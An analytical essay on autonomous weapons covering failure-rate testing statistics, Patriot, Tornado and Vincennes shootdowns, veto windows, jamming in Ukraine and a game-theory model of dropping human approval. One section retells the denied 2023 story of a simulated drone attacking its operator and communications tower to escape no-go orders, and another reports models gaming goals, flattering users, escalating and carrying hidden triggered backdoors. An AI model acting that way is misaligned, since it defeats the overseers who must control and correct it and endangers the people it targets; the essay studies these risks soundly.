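If a weapon fails with probability *p* in each test, and the tests are independent, the chance of *n* tests without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a failure rate of 1% and 300 tests, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. After 300 tests without a failure, testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. For any large *n*, setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives an upper limit on the failure rate of roughly 3/*n*.

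| Clean tests | Failure rate is below (95% confidence) | Failures this still allows in 10,000 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | up to about 1,000 |
| 300 | 1% | up to 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | up to 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | up to 1 |

A single failure raises the price. To claim a rate below 1% after one failure, the testers need about 470 tests in all.

Medical researchers apply the same rule to the side effects of drugs. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that detecting no harmful events does not prove that a treatment causes none, and tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for them. Likewise, a weapon trial with no civilian vehicles on the range cannot show whether the weapon would attack them, no matter how many tanks it hits.

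The tests also have to be independent, and they seldom are. Salako and Muhammad (2026) concede in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that this assumption is approximate at best for self-driving car software. If the software treats each vehicle the same way every time, ten passes over the same 30 vehicles count as only 30 tests, not 300, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 1% to about 10%.

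Salako and Muhammad also tie each result to one software version and a narrow set of conditions, such as dry daytime driving in a city at 10 to 15 metres per second. The same junction at a different speed counts as a different set of conditions. For a weapon, the conditions would include terrain, season, the enemy's countermeasures and which parts of the system are working. Devitt describes a drone that normally identifies targets through its own software, a human operator and separate intelligence. If it loses communications, it has only its software, and tests with all three are poor evidence for what it will do. Devitt suggests the drone may then have to withdraw.

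Records can also mislead when they count failures without giving their type. Salako and Muhammad found that assessors using such records can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when they try to be cautious. For a weapon, such a log would show ten failures whether the weapon missed ten tanks or attacked ten buses.

The calculation assumes that failures happen by chance, but an enemy can cause them deliberately. If a certain paint pattern causes an error and appears on one vehicle in a thousand during trials, the failure rate is 0.1%. Once the enemy discovers the pattern and paints it on all its vehicles, the rate approaches 100%.

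Testing alone is not a practical way to show that a system meets a very low failure rate. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, mention a possible target for self-driving cars of one fatal event in 10 billion miles. By the 3/*n* rule, showing this would take 30 billion miles without a death. Waymo had driven a little over 20 million miles at the time, about 1/1,500 of that distance.

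Zhao and colleagues offer a partial way out, which is to combine tests with what engineers already have good reason to believe. Suppose they have grounds for being 80% sure that the failure rate is at most ε = 0.0001. After *n* clean tests, the probability that the rate is below *p* is then at least

0.8(1 − ε)ⁿ / [0.8(1 − ε)ⁿ + 0.2(1 − *p*)ⁿ].

For *p* = 1%, this reaches 95% confidence after about 160 tests instead of 300. The 80% is hard to justify, however. With ordinary software, engineers can point to a checked design, but they mostly lack ways to prove that a learned one is correct. Zhao and colleagues would base much of the prior confidence on simple safety devices that need not involve machine learning, such as one that brings a car to a stop.

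Scharre (2023), of the think tank CNAS, noticed that the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons required tests to "ensure" that the weapons work as expected, while the 2023 version requires tests to "provide sufficient confidence" that they do. The new requirement is softer, as Scharre says, but no finite number of tests could have met the old one. Much now depends on how much confidence officials treat as sufficient.

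### After a software update

When developers retrain a recogniser, they may change values throughout the network. The new version may handle some kinds of lorry better and others worse, and nobody can tell which kinds by inspecting those values. The 300 clean tests were run on the old version, so the new one, taken by itself, has no test record. An armed force that updated its software every week and ran 300 tests each time would run 15,600 tests a year.

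According to Zhao and colleagues, thoroughly retraining a system or moving it to another country can give it a new, unknown failure rate. The old test results still provide some evidence if the assessors can justify a belief about how the old and new failure rates are related, for instance that the new version is no worse. Rerunning the old tests helps support such a belief, but less so if the developers used those tests to tune the new version.

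War makes the problem worse because it gives militaries a strong reason to update their systems quickly. If the commander of Zaporizhzhia's air defences is right that Russia is looking for its drones' mistakes in order to correct them, each correction removes a known fault but produces a version with much less evidence behind it. The U.S. Department of Defense requires monitoring for changes in design or surroundings that call for more testing, and a new senior review if the algorithms or intended environment differ enough to fall outside the earlier approval. Projects may not always follow these rules in practice. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes a congressional watchdog's finding that the department's AI projects, including weapons, do not always closely follow its own AI guidelines.

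### The drone that attacked its operator

Every surprise so far has come from software doing what its training made it do, but a 2023 story seemed to show something more like rebellion. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference about a simulated drone trained with rewards for destroying anti-aircraft missile sites. A human gave the final go or no-go. Willison (2023) reproduced the Society's summary, in which the drone treated the no-go orders as interference and attacked the operator. Jalopnik's *Colonel "Misspoke", AI Drone Didn't Actually 'Kill' A Human Operator* quoted Hamilton as adding that when the trainers deducted points for attacking the operator, the drone destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

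No such simulation took place. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators* (2023) reports that the Air Force denied running one and that Hamilton admitted he misspoke. The scenario was a thought experiment from outside the military, though Hamilton still called the result "a plausible outcome".

The story is therefore not evidence about any weapon, but it fairly illustrates a badly specified goal. If a drone earns 10 points for destroying a site and nothing for obeying a no-go order, it loses the chance to earn 10 points each time it obeys. Deducting 50 points for killing the operator discourages that attack, but the drone could still avoid the order by destroying the communications tower that transmits it. If the developers gave 10 points for obeying, the drone would have little to gain from either attack, but they would have to think of that in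 advance.

The story also assumes that the drone's software could connect the lost points with the operator's orders, locate the source of those orders, and direct an attack there. Nothing in the published descriptions of the Zaporizhzhia drone suggests that it could do this. It had no link to an operator, so it received no orders during the flight that it could have disobeyed.

### General-purpose models

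The most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software and carry out long plans, come much closer to what the story requires. Rosen and Anderson-Samways report that researchers have seen such models game their goals in experiments and tell users what they want to hear. In simulated nuclear crises, models showed a marked tendency to escalate under time pressure. Research also suggests that someone could tamper with a model to make it behave normally until a particular trigger appears, and that standard safety measures may not remove the hidden behaviour. Tests that don't include the trigger would be almost worthless for detecting it.

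Experiments have now shown that machines can act against their users' intentions, but it is less clear what this means for weapons. The memo's military examples are illustrations, and the experiments do not measure how often such failures would happen in military use. The results hardly apply to a small recogniser that labels vehicles, because it cannot form a plan to get around its operator.

They apply more directly to decision-support systems. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that US Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude through Maven in the war with Iran. If a model in that position departed from its instructions, the likely sign would be a skewed target list or an estimate of civilian deaths that was too low, either of which is much harder to spot than a drone turning round. A person would still have to approve the strike, but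 an armed force that put such a model in charge of an autonomous weapon would remove that check.

### Tested machines and frightened soldiers

People are hard to predict too. A soldier who is exhausted, or has just seen a friend die, may shoot at anything that moves. Software feels no fear, and testers can put it through the same ambush 3,000 times. Devitt asks whether humans should not control some decisions, and suggests that a weapon could be justified in choosing between two aiming points if it can compare the harm from each faster than a person can. The title of Stassis (2026), *‘Let the AI do it’*, quotes a blunter remark that a former US Air Force secretary made in July 2026 when comparing machines with human operators.

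The argument has force, and a weapon's failures should not be compared with the record of a perfect soldier. But a system can give the same answer every time and still be unpredictable. A recogniser may mistake a certain lorry for a rocket launcher every time, and people may not find out until that lorry appears.

Copies of the same software also fail together. Suppose 100 soldiers each face one difficult decision a day and get 2% of them wrong, independently of each other. They make about two mistakes a day in total, and very rarely more than six. Now suppose 100 copies of a program replace them. Every copy decides correctly on 98% of days, but on the other 2%, conditions occur that make every copy wrong. The average is still two mistakes a day, but the mistakes come 100 at a time. A commander might see a month of perfect results just before a day when every copy is wrong.

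People can also hold fire for reasons that nobody wrote down. Devitt retells an episode from Scharre's time as a soldier in Afghanistan, when a young girl herding goats circled a sniper team and reported its position to the Taliban by radio. The soldiers did not target her. An autonomous weapon might have, perhaps lawfully. One story cannot establish how often soldiers hold fire, and other soldiers have fired when they should not have. Finding out whether people or machines judge better would require testing both on the same task in the same conditions.

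The case for an autonomous weapon is strongest when its task is narrow and there are few other objects to confuse with a target, as with a ship's gun firing at missiles over open sea. The case is much weaker when the weapon relies on target-recognition software that its developers retrained last month and its users have just moved to another front.

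## Speed and the time left to stop an attack

Air defence has the longest record of people supervising weapons that can fire by themselves. In automatic mode, the crew's job is to stop the weapon when it is wrong, and how well they can do that depends partly on how many seconds they have.

### Calculating the veto window

A battery has to fire before an incoming missile gets too close to stop. The crew's veto window is the distance between the point of detection and the last point for firing, divided by the closing speed, minus the time the machine needs for its own work:

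veto window = (detection distance − last firing distance) / closing speed − machine time

Suppose, with invented figures, that a radar detects a missile 20 km away and the battery must fire by the time it is 5 km away. The missile covers those 15 km in 50 seconds at 300 metres per second, and in 17 seconds at 900. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) catalogues 28 air-defence systems from public sources and gives reported response times of about six seconds between detection and firing for several short-range ones, including the Goalkeeper naval gun and Russia's Pantsir-S1. Subtracting six seconds of machine time leaves 44 seconds for the slower missile and 11 for the faster one.

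The crew gets those seconds only if the weapon needs their approval to fire. In automatic mode it can fire as soon as it is ready, so the operator has six seconds to prevent the shot even when the missile is slow. The other 44 seconds come after the weapon has fired. In this example, switching to automatic mode reduces the operator's time more than tripling the missile's speed does.

### One supervisor and ten missiles

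If ten missiles arrive together and a supervisor needs 15 seconds to review each, the reviews take 150 seconds.

| | Missiles at 300 m/s | Missiles at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Time from detection to last firing point | 50 s | 17 s |
| Time left after 6 s of machine time | 44 s | 11 s |
| Reviews one supervisor can finish | 2 | 0 |
| Missiles nobody has reviewed, out of ten | 8 | 10 |

Five supervisors who divided the work perfectly could review all ten of the slower missiles. Extra staff would not help against the faster ones, because nobody could finish even one review in time.

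If the weapon needs approval for each shot, it lets the unreviewed missiles through. If it fires unless somebody stops it, it shoots at all of them, including any friendly aircraft mistaken for missiles. A commander who expects a mass attack has a good reason to choose the second mode, in which the supervisor still has a formal right to stop every shot. Marijan warns in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* that human judgment becomes procedural when machine output outpaces review.

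### The Patriot's automatic mode

The Patriot, which the US Army has fielded since 1984, shoots down both aircraft and ballistic missiles. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an Army psychologist who worked on the system for more than 35 years, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a defence against nuclear missiles that the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s. Once someone had approved the start of an engagement, Safeguard's computer carried out most of it. That suited a nuclear war at the edge of space, but the Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where many friendly aircraft fly.

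The Army's first instructions therefore told crews not to use automatic mode. But in the 1991 Gulf War, crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrived too fast for a person to take part in each step. The Army came out of the war very confident in the Patriot, on weak evidence. Official figures credited the system with destroying 79% of the Scuds fired at Saudi Arabia and 40% of those fired at Israel, but a congressional report that Bode and Watts cite put the total below 9%. Over the next twelve years, the Army shortened its operators' training and staffed the batteries with less experienced crews.

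### The Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a British Tornado jet was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. It had just begun to descend when a Patriot missile hit it and killed both crew members.

The inquiry summary, the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), explains how this happened. The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared on their screen for an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, apparently coming straight at them. The software classified missiles partly by their flight profile. Its criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have, so a descending Tornado fitted them.

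The crew had one independent check, a radio system called identification friend or foe (IFF), which sends a coded challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The Tornado did not answer, because its IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery had also not loaded the codes for a simpler IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. Without it, the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and they lacked the wider picture of the airspace that might have led them to recognise a friendly aircraft.

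The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, four times the review time in the example above. That might have been enough time, because the British board found that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

According to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the aircraft's failed IFF, found no negligence, and concluded that the crew that fired had followed the procedures and rules of engagement. The British board agreed that the crew had complied, but it listed the rules themselves, the classification criteria and the training among eight contributory factors. The British account is more convincing, because an IFF failure is foreseeable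 and the procedures for handling one worked only if the aircrew knew about it.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. They left the Patriots in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so no missile could launch until someone made a launcher ready.

On 2 April a ballistic missile appeared on the system's displays. The tactical director, the officer in charge at the battalion's command post, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare and either did not know or forgot that the batteries were still in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready, destroying a US Navy F/A-18 and killing its pilot.

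Accounts differ on what the system had detected. According to Central Command's version, summarised in a press report in the AI Incident Database, a battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and notified the coordination centre, which made the same mistake. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) also described the jet as misclassified. Ten years later, Hawley wrote that there had been no object on the reported path, only a false track caused by radar interference. On this account, the interceptor switched on its own seeker near the end of its flight to search for the nonexistent missile, and detected the jet instead.

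Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, describe people as "in the loop" in both shootings, with the final decision to fire. This fits badly with Hawley's account of the F/A-18 shooting, in which a person gave the order that released the missile without knowing that it would. Commanders had added a human step without making its effect clear to the person taking it.

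Crews can also abort a Patriot missile in flight, and an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not doing so. Hawley thought the recommendation was unfair and relied on hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

### From supervisor to spectator

American Patriot units made eleven engagements in the 2003 campaign, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, noted that the coalition flew about 41,000 flights during the same period, more than 4,000 for every missile. The system therefore engaged about one friendly flight in 20,500. By the 3/*n* rule from the previous section, testers would have needed more than 60,000 flights without a mistake to show that the rate was below one in 20,500. Yet two of the eleven engagements, or 18%, were mistakes. The wide search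 in the worked example about vehicles had the same problem.

Ramos (2026) argues in *We Shot the Wrong People*, from experience as an Army Ranger, that autonomous weapons should not make lethal decisions in close ground combat but may work in the sky, which is "low-clutter, structured, and predictable". This may be true at high altitude or over open ocean. But the airspace around Kuwait and Iraq in 2003 was structured, with published speeds and heights for returning aircraft, and the Tornado was following them when the missile hit it.

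Even with an 18% error rate, using the veto more often helps only if operators can tell the false alarms from the real missiles. If they cannot, and they stop two of the eleven shots at random, on average they will prevent 0.4 of the two mistaken shots and let through 1.6 of the nine real missiles. They would do better to approve everything unless they considered the loss of a friendly aircraft more than four times as bad as the harm from a missile. An operator with no other information therefore has a fairly sound reason to follow the machine, even without automation bias.

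The Patriot's operators lacked much of the information they needed. Operational tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but according to Hawley, the Army did not cover this in the operators' training, which consisted largely of "rote drills". The Defense Science Board found the displays and software poorly suited to the conditions of the war. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), operators had concentrated on ballistic missiles for twelve years, and some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the air had declined.

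The commander of the Army's air-defence centre asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep operators alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley doubts anyone can do this reliably. People are poor at keeping watch when nothing happens, and when something does, they need time to work out what the machine has been doing. In Hawley's view, an automated weapon with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated, whatever its official mode. Hawley is also no longer sure what adequate training for this job would be.

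After the second shooting, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, without its approval for each shot. This protected friendly aircraft, but ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a unit to request approval. Hawley says the change effectively removed the Patriot from combat, and that it was lucky no more missiles came.

The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control, with new software, displays and training to support it. By 2017 the Army had taught crews to question the system's classifications and had added checks to the firing process. But training was not much longer than before, and when tests departed from the script, crews still made the kind of mistake that had killed the airmen in 2003.

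### The USS Vincennes

In the best-known counter-case, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) cites this as a case of harmful algorithm aversion. According to the paper, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and relied on their own mistaken judgment.

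Bode and Watts report that, according to the Pentagon's inquiry, the Aegis combat system could not determine aircraft types and left that task to people. Its underlying data were correct. It showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew told the captain it was descending, as an attacker might. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* describes how the same errors entered the first official account, which had the plane diving outside its air corridor at more than 500 miles an hour. The inquiry found that it was climbing inside the corridor at 400 to 475 miles an hour.

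The ship's crew also recalled a military identification signal. According to the fact-checking site Snopes, no console showed one, and the signal the consoles did show is used by both military and civilian aircraft. The ship sent warnings on emergency frequencies but not on the air traffic control frequencies that an airliner's pilots would have been most likely to answer. The ship's crew then treated the silence as a sign of hostility.

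The design of Aegis seems to have contributed to the confusion about altitude. The system first labelled the airliner track 4474, then automatically changed this to 4131 and reassigned the old number to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier far away. The captain did not know about the change. Anyone who asked about 4474 would have received accurate data about the Navy aircraft, which, unlike the airliner, was descending.

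The captain of the Vincennes also had little time, though far more than the Patriot crew's minute. The airliner appeared on radar at 10:47 and he decided to fire at 10:51, during a skirmish with Iranian gunboats. A year earlier, the captain of another American ship, the Stark, had watched an Iraqi jet for an hour without firing, and the jet's missiles killed 37 sailors. The Navy then loosened its rules so that captains could shoot earlier. The captain of the frigate Sides, however, held fire because the airliner was not behaving like a warplane. The Sides had no Aegis but was receiving the same radar data as the Vincennes.

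The case shows that requiring a human decision does not guarantee a better one. The crew of the Vincennes read the displays, interpreted them and chose to fire, and the 290 people on the aircraft would probably have lived if the crew had checked one altitude figure on the screen. The case is weaker evidence that Aegis would have done better alone, because the system was not equipped to decide whether the aircraft was civilian.

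No one faced disciplinary action after the inquiry. The defence secretary promised changes to the displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators, as the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported.

### What happened to the operator's job

Bode and Watts argue that these cases are part of a longer trend. Over several decades, manufacturers and armed forces automated one task after another, and operators went from active control to passive supervision. Their remaining job is small but extremely hard, because they do almost nothing for long periods and then must know within seconds what else is in the air, how the software classifies objects, and why it might be wrong this time.

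Bode and Watts hold that a person controls a particular attack only if they understand how the system selects targets and where it tends to fail, know enough about the situation, can question the machine's output, and can stop the attack. The soldiers who fired on the Tornado could have stopped the attack by holding their fire. But they had not learned about the software's known errors, they had no wide picture of the airspace, and the Army had taught them to trust the system.

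The catalogue of 28 systems supports the broad trend but not detailed claims about how crews work. It relies partly on manufacturers' advertising. A system that can fire automatically may also seldom do so, and the rules for its use are mostly secret. Bode and Watts chose cases for detailed study because those cases ended in disaster, so they cannot show how often supervision succeeds.

In some of these cases, it is unclear how much automation contributed. On 8 January 2020, an Iranian Tor-M1 battery shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran, killing 176 people. According to an Iranian commander, the crew had been warned repeatedly of incoming cruise missiles, mistook the airliner for one, and could not get through to ask permission to fire. They had about ten seconds to decide. Bode and Watts think the battery was probably in manual mode, because the software would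 not have classified an airliner as a cruise missile. If so, a person made the mistake, with little time and almost no outside information. Bode and Watts object that blaming "human error" hides how the technology shaped the decision. That is a fair criticism of the reprimand the Patriot inquiries recommended, but it is harder to support here because nobody has confirmed which mode the battery was in.

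### Two fast systems facing each other

So far only one side in each encounter has had a machine that could fire. In the previous section's border-patrol example, two such machines could keep shooting at each other after a single mistake. Their supervisors' concern is how many shots the machines can exchange before anyone intervenes.

Suppose two opposing autonomous weapons each take six seconds to detect a shot and fire back, ignoring the time the shots spend in flight. The first weapon fires by mistake. If a supervisor needs 15 seconds to review that shot, the two weapons will have fired a total of three shots before the supervisor decides. After a minute they will have fired 11. If an officer needs five minutes to reach the other side by telephone, they will have fired 51 by then.

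Each supervisor can also switch off only one of the two systems, and would have to do it under fire. Stopping first might end the exchange, or it might leave the supervisor's own side undefended against a system that keeps shooting. The veto is therefore much less attractive than in the Tornado case, where holding fire would have ended the incident.

Horowitz and colleagues call such systems tightly coupled because one action directly causes the next, leaving little time or opportunity for a person to step in. Their example of a looser arrangement is from 1983, when a Soviet warning system reported five American nuclear missiles with the highest confidence. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, put the odds of a real attack at about even and reported a malfunction to his superiors. His doubt was enough to stop the false alarm from going further because a person stood between the warning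 and any response.

They base their warning about machine-speed escalation mainly on how such systems work, and they know of no war that has started by accident. A small exchange of this kind did happen in the 2003 campaign, though one side was a person. On 25 March, between the two Patriot shootings, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy's and fired on it. Both belonged to the same coalition and could in principle have talked to each other, which opposing forces usually cannot do in time.

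### Time that machines can give back

Machines can also give people more time, and in some settings they clearly do. Horowitz and colleagues expect that automation, used properly, could process warnings and pass on orders faster, giving leaders more time to think in a nuclear crisis. In air defence, Hawley accepts that a mass missile attack would overwhelm people who had to approve every shot. The Patriot's record against its intended targets in 2003 supports this. It engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. Eight of the engagements succeeded and the ninth probably did, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths.

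The formula for the veto window shows that earlier detection can add much more time than faster software. Faster software can save only the machine time, so even instantaneous software would leave the operator no more than 17 seconds against the missile flying at 900 metres per second. To give the operator the same 44 seconds as against the slower missile, the radar would have to detect the faster one at 50 km instead of 20 km.

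Better sensors can also shorten each review. The maker of the Crotale, a French short-range system, says its infrared camera lets an operator see whether an object is a dangerous aircraft or a toy drone, which radar cannot do. If the camera cut a review from 15 seconds to 5, one supervisor could check eight of the ten slower missiles instead of two.

But commanders can give up the extra time to pursue other goals. The designers of Aegis gave it a long-range radar partly so that its operators would have longer to judge what they saw. The Navy then sent the Aegis cruiser Vincennes close to an airfield used by both civilian and military aircraft, where its operators lost much of that time.

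An automatic gun can also give a captain more time to decide. A captain who trusts it to stop a missile at the last moment can wait before shooting at an unidentified aircraft. But the gun has to work and the rules have to permit waiting, and after the attack on the Stark the US Navy changed its rules to favor shooting sooner.

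## Jamming, staff shortages and competition

The Russian and Ukrainian armies keep handing more of each attack to software. Patriot crews used automatic mode because ballistic missiles left them too little time, but that hardly explains the shift in Ukraine, where most attack drones are slow enough for a pilot to watch all the way to the target. Ukrainian officials also say they want people to have the final say. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the defence ministry's AI centre, told AP (2026) that "it's not about reaching 100% autonomy". In BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*, a deputy defence minister said a human should make the final decision where civilians or surrendering soldiers might be at risk.

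### Jamming and the veto

Pilots fly most small attack drones by radio, and jammers drown out the pictures and commands with noise. Radio signals weaken with the square of the distance, so a jammer 1 km from the drone reaches it with 400 times the power of an equally strong transmitter 20 km away. Because armies put jammers near what they want to protect, the link is most likely to fail near the end of the flight, when the pilot would confirm the target or turn the drone away.

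Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who served with a Ukrainian drone team from late 2024, was disillusioned because jamming threw so many drones off course. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) reports that terminal guidance has since largely solved this problem. The pilot marks a target on the screen, and software keeps the camera on it and steers the drone the rest of the way, even if the link fails. Breaking Defense (2025) puts this last stretch at 100 to 1,000 metres. A pilot with the call sign Mex, quoted in The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones*, hit what looked like a Russian tank about 20 km away and thought the hit would probably have been impossible without the software.

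As an invented example, suppose jamming cuts the link to 60 out of 100 drones in the last few hundred metres. If every drone needs its pilot until impact, only 40 can attack. With terminal guidance, all 100 can. An army without it would have to launch 250 drones to make 100 attacks. Terminal guidance means the pilot can't abort at the end, but this is a small loss of control because a person has still chosen the target. At 100 km/h, a drone covers the last 1,000 metres in 36 seconds and the last 100 in less than 4.

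People lose much more control if the link fails before the drone is close enough for the pilot to make out a target. The pilot then cannot mark a target for terminal guidance to follow, so the software has to find one unless the army calls off such flights. Once a drone is jammed, the inputs people made before launch are the only human control left, and Castellanos-Jankiewicz points out that only those inputs still matter for legal liability.

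Armies have other ways to keep the pilot connected. A drone can trail a fibre-optic cable, which can't be jammed, but the cable adds weight and limits where the drone can fly. A satellite link reaches much farther but depends on whoever runs the satellites. In November 2026, new speed restrictions on Starshield, SpaceX's military satellite service, disrupted Ukrainian crews who hunt Russian drones. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, relays a report that after three days every mission using the service had failed. Losing a link this way, like losing one to jamming, gives commanders a reason to want drones that don't need one.

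### Too few pilots

A tired, frightened or badly trained pilot can miss even when the link works, and Ukraine is short of soldiers of every kind. A developer for Ukraine's National Guard, who goes by "Walrus", says in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* that autonomous drones could let one operator strike several targets at once. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company develops such systems, told the BBC that the soldier would need no piloting skills and only have to press a button in a phone app.

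Russia makes the shortage worse by hunting pilots. RBC-Ukraine's *AI will remove drone operators from battlefield* (2025) describes a Russian unit called Rubicon whose task is to find and attack them. Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital minister, said the goal was for an operator to control a battlefield drone from any city in the country, with autonomy to follow. Remote operation protects the pilot and leaves the decision with a person, but the longer link gives the enemy more places to break it, which tends to bring back the problem of jamming.

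Armies can also automate the flying while a person still chooses the target. Ukrinform's *New Ukrainian drone system automates 95% of Shahed interceptions* describes a system for intercepting the Shahed, a long-range attack drone that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities. The operator selects the Shahed and authorises the attack, and the system does nearly everything else. This looks like a good use of automation because it reduces the need for scarce skilled operators, a person still approves each attack, and a Shahed has nobody on board.

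But approval is then the slowest step. If a manual interception takes a pilot 15 minutes and an authorisation takes 30 seconds, one operator can authorise 30 interceptions in the time one used to take. A commander who is short of staff will be tempted to assign all 30, which leaves no spare time for a doubtful case. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who made the drones used in the Bakhmut test, is building a battery of 64 interceptors that needs people only at the last step, according to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026). At 15 seconds per review, one person could approve only 20 of them in a five-minute attack. The obvious ways to use the other 44 are to hire more reviewers, which the army cannot do, or to drop the review.

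### Casualties and the cost of waiting

Officials often defend autonomy by saying it will save soldiers' lives. In NV's *Fedorov says robots and drones should replace troops wherever possible*, Fedorov makes this case for robots and drones in general, and it is a strong one. President Zelenskyy said land drones supported more than 20,000 missions in three months of 2026, including delivering supplies and evacuating wounded soldiers.

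But a soldier who drives a supply robot from a cellar is just as safe if the robot never chooses a target. The argument supports sending machines in place of people much better than letting machines decide whom to attack. It weighs against requiring human approval only when waiting for approval is dangerous, such as when an enemy drone team is about to launch.

Suppose a second look at each target takes a minute, one such delay in 200 leads to a soldier's death, and one second look in 500 saves a civilian. Over 1,000 attacks, five soldiers would die because of the delay and two civilians would be saved, so a commander who values their lives equally would drop the second look. Near a village, a second look might save one civilian in every 50 attacks, or 20 in 1,000, so the same commander should keep it. These figures are invented, and commanders don't have real ones. They do learn the names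 of soldiers who died during a delay. But if the drone sent back no pictures, they may never hear of the civilians a second look would have saved, so they will judge waiting to be worse than it is.

### Competition as a two-player choice

Tsvok told AP that Ukraine has to decide faster than the enemy and that AI is a matter of survival. Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, has predicted that by 2027 people will be partly or fully removed from deciding which targets to attack, according to Euromaidan Press. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) argues that if one side fields swarms that attack without human approval, others will feel compelled to automate their defences.

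The argument can be written as a game in which two armies each choose whether to keep human approval of every attack or drop it. An army that drops it alone gains a military advantage *a*, and its enemy loses the same amount. If both drop it, the advantages cancel out. Dropping approval also lowers an army's score by *c* whatever the enemy does, because its machines sometimes hit its own troops or waste ammunition, and its allies may object. If both armies keep approval, each scores zero. If only one drops it, that army scores *a* − *c* and its enemy scores −*a*. If both drop it, each scores −*c*. With *a* = 3 and *c* = 1, the scores are as follows, with the first army's listed first.

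| | Second army keeps approval | Second army drops it |
|---|---|---|
| First army keeps approval | 0, 0 | −3, 2 |
| First army drops it | 2, −3 | −1, −1 |

Each army scores 2 points more by dropping approval, whatever the other does. Both therefore drop it and score −1, although both would have scored 0 by keeping it. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it arises whenever *c* is above zero but below *a*.

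In this game, dropping approval gains the first army *a* − *c* whether or not the enemy has dropped it, so the usual argument, "if they do it, we must", does not follow. What the enemy does matters only if keeping approval becomes a greater handicap against an enemy who has dropped it, perhaps because that enemy attacks with too many weapons for people to approve each response. Suppose *c* is 2, and the advantage of dropping approval is 1 against an enemy who keeps it but 3 against one who doesn't. An army that drops approval alone then scores −1, one that keeps it alone scores −3, and if both drop it they score −2 each. Each army now does best to keep approval as long as the other does.

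The two games call for different remedies. In the prisoner's dilemma, a promise to keep approval is worthless unless the penalty for breaking it exceeds *a* − *c*. In the second game, each army only needs to be fairly sure that the other will keep approval. With these numbers, an army should drop approval once it thinks the enemy is more likely than not to have done so. Suspicion can therefore end restraint that both sides wanted. It is hard to dispel because the same drone can carry either kind of software and, as Small Wars Journal notes, a drone without a data link may leave no operator logs or video.

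Weapons suppliers can face a similar choice. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* (Hiebert, 2026) quotes the researcher Luke Barnes on the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to license its models for fully autonomous weapons. Barnes warned that a government starts "a race to the bottom" when it rewards the first company to cross an ethical line.

### When dropping approval does not pay

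Both games assume that autonomous weapons work. Suppose jamming stops 60 of 100 piloted drones before their pilots can see a target, and 80% of the remaining 40 hit a worthwhile target, making 32 hits. If all 100 autonomous drones arrive, more than 32 must find and hit a worthwhile target to do better. If fewer than 32 do, *a* is negative, and an army that wants to win should keep its pilots whatever the enemy does.

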